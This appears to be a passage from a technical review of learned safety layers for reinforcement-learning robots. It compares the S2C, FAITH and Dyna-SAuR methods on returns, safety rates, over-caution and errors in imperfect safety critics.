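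*Turning Safety into Competence* describes S2C, a method that trains the safety layer first. A robot learns to stay safe while a simulated opponent tries to make it fail. This training produces a fallback policy and a critic that estimates how safe each action is. The layer then stays fixed while two robots learn to compete. If the critic rejects a proposed action, the layer searches for the nearest action that the critic accepts, and uses the fallback if it finds none. The paper also extends the optimality theorem to games. If both players have perfect layers and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the unfiltered game. This guarantee does not hold against an opponent that ignores the safety rules.

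Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train the layer and the policy side by side. A critic predicts the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot then does its best to avoid harm. A second network learns to correct proposals by minimising

‖a_executed − a_proposed‖² + λ · max(predicted harm + margin, 0).

Harm is negative or zero as long as the robot is safe. The first term keeps corrections small, and λ sets the weight on safety. If every action is harmful, the formula still favours the least harmful one, whereas an ordinary projection has no solution. The policy learns only from the task reward. Training itself is not safe, because the critic needs examples of failure.

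*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method meant to avoid failures during training as well. It first trains seven neural networks on recorded data to predict what the machine will do next. Where the networks disagree, the prediction is uncertain. The safety layer is trained only in this learned model, where it has to avoid both failures and uncertain situations. The policy then collects new data under the layer's protection. This data makes the model certain about more situations, so the next version of the layer can be more permissive.

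The theorem assumes a fixed safety layer, but in FAITH and Dyna-SAuR the layer changes during training. Both methods reduce this mismatch by keeping the layer fixed while they update the policy. Dyna-SAuR also trains a new policy from scratch for each new layer.

### A task where the losses can be separated

Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a task simple enough to solve exactly, much like the parking cart. An object moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay between −1 and +1, but the reward is highest at −2 and +2, so the best return requires leaving the allowed range. The table compares controllers on this task. The "simplified" layers use a barrier function that ignores the limit on acceleration.

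| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, calculated exactly | −219.4 | 100% |
| PPO trained with an exact layer | −219.4 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.6 | 100% |
| PPO trained with a simplified layer, cautious setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| PPO trained with a simplified layer, loose setting | −187.5 | 0% |

In the loose setting, an unsafe policy can earn at least 32 points more than the best safe one, so the rule lowers the best possible return by at least that much. The cautious setting lowers the return by a further 22 points, probably mostly through over-caution. PPO with an exact layer came within 0.03 points of the best safe controller, so incomplete learning had almost no effect on its return. This comparison tests the optimality theorem more directly than the car experiments do, because the best safe return is known. FAITH had to learn its layer as well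 as its policy, and lost only 1.3 points.

FAITH also did better than methods that build safety into the policy's objective through penalties or adjustable weights. On this task it had the highest return of the methods that stayed safe, and on the circle task from Safety Gymnasium it was the only method without violations. Each result comes from three training runs.

### Returns on harder tasks

Zhang and colleagues then trained a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints to keep its whole body out of protected areas, such as the space around a person. The robot follows walking commands in both tasks, and in one it is also pushed at the start. For comparison, they ran a policy trained without a safety layer, both alone and with a simplified layer that corrects the robot's walking speed and direction. Each result covers 4,096 episodes.

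| Controller | Walking: safe | Walking: return | Push: safe | Push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Simplified layer, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Simplified layer, looser setting | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

In the walking task, FAITH kept 97% of the return that the robot earned without a safety layer. The looser simplified layer kept almost as much but had about 12 unsafe episodes, compared with 2 for FAITH. The simplified layers were tested with a policy that had never trained with them, so FAITH's advantage may not come only from a better layer.

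The loss in performance is clearer in the push task, where FAITH's return was 31% lower than that of the most cautious simplified layer. Its safety rate was less than one percentage point higher, a difference that could be due to chance. When the robot could not otherwise stay clear of the protected area, it gave up its balance and fell away from it, which Zhang and colleagues do not count as unsafe. In the episodes where every controller failed, the robot intruded an average of 0.153 metres into the protected area with FAITH, compared with 0.165 to 0.175 metres with the simplified layers and 0.253 metres without a safety layer.

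In the S2C contests, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a small field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot that breaks a safety rule by falling, leaving the field or causing a collision loses at once, so safety and success largely coincide. The researchers compared S2C with four methods that teach safety through the objective or by ending the episode. They also tested each of the four with the S2C layer added after training. The averages cover five training runs per method and games against all the other methods.

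| Training | Wins | Safe games | Wins with added layer | Safe games with added layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Adjustable penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

The added layer made the other robots nearly as safe as S2C's but did little to raise their win rates. S2C robots had learned feints and sudden turns earlier in training, which the researchers attribute to the layer keeping them upright while they experimented. S2C was also the hardest to exploit. Its most successful opponent won 11 percentage points more games than it lost, compared with 54 to 75 points for the other methods' most successful opponents. However, these opponents came from the same nine groups, and a robot trained specifically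 to beat S2C might do better.

Real robots also played against a person, with ten attacking and ten defending trials per method. S2C succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the next best method in 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CPO's robot had no violations in defence, but it also never stopped the attacker.

The loss in return is clearer with Dyna-SAuR. Eisele and colleagues trained ten agents per method on each of two tasks: balancing a pole on a cart while moving it to a goal near the end of its track, and controlling a simulated two-legged walker. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than every comparison method, and at most one failure per training run on the cart. Its return was the highest of the safe methods on the cart, and about equal to that of an adjustable-penalty version of PPO on the walker. But a similar model-based method without any safety mechanism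 had a higher return on both tasks. The experiments do not show how much of that gap comes from the rule, from over-caution or from incomplete learning.

### When the learned layer is wrong

A learned layer can let unsafe actions through or block safe ones. Letting unsafe actions through may even raise the return, and FAITH's formula shows how. Suppose accelerations above 0.5 are unsafe, the agent proposes 1, and the predicted harm is a − 0.5. With λ at 1 or more and no margin, the layer executes 0.5. With λ = 0.4, it executes 0.8, because the benefit of a smaller correction outweighs the harm.

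Zhang and colleagues saw this effect when they cut the maximum λ to a quarter in the task with the moving object. The average return rose from −220.6 to −208.2, but only 0.01% of episodes were safe. Training with a faulty layer rewards an agent for exploiting the fault if doing so raises its return. A higher return with a layer is therefore an improvement only if the safety rate has not fallen.

A critic can also be wrong about actions missing from its data. FAITH normally lets its backup policy take over occasionally during training to collect examples of such actions. Without these examples, the safety rate in the same task fell to 84% on average and varied widely between training runs. Similarly, Dalal and colleagues found that training their simpler layer on episodes that each repeated a single random action made its predictions more accurate but the layer less effective, so average accuracy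 is a poor guide to how well a layer will work.

S2C's theory assumes a perfect safety layer and does not yet give a guarantee for imperfect ones. Its robots still had a safety violation in 10% of games. Some of these may have been collisions that the opponent caused, because the measure depends on distance and not on who was at fault.

Simulating the outcome of each decision can catch some of a network's mistakes. In the car experiments, both safety layers used the same learned fallback policy, but only the one that relied on the network's estimate allowed violations. The other used simulation to check that the fallback would stop the car.

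Dyna-SAuR tends to be too cautious because it treats uncertainty as failure. Eisele and colleagues compared five of its cart models with the true dynamics on a grid of states. Predictions the method classified as certain had small errors, but predictions were also accurate in a much larger region that the layer still avoided. When the researchers removed the term that rewards a permissive layer, the cart stayed safe, but its return in the warehouse fell from 8 to 6. The walker's return stopped improving early, and the researchers suspect that the certain region expands too slowly when there are many variables.

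The failure counts in these studies also leave out failures in the data used to build the safety layer. Dalal and colleagues used 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, with each episode ending if the agent broke a limit. The fallback policy for the simulated car trained for 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the policies that used it. Dyna-SAuR needed 30,000 recorded steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker, collected without safety constraints. Such data is easy to get if a simulator or old operating records can supply it, but a new machine with neither would have to run without a safety layer to collect it.
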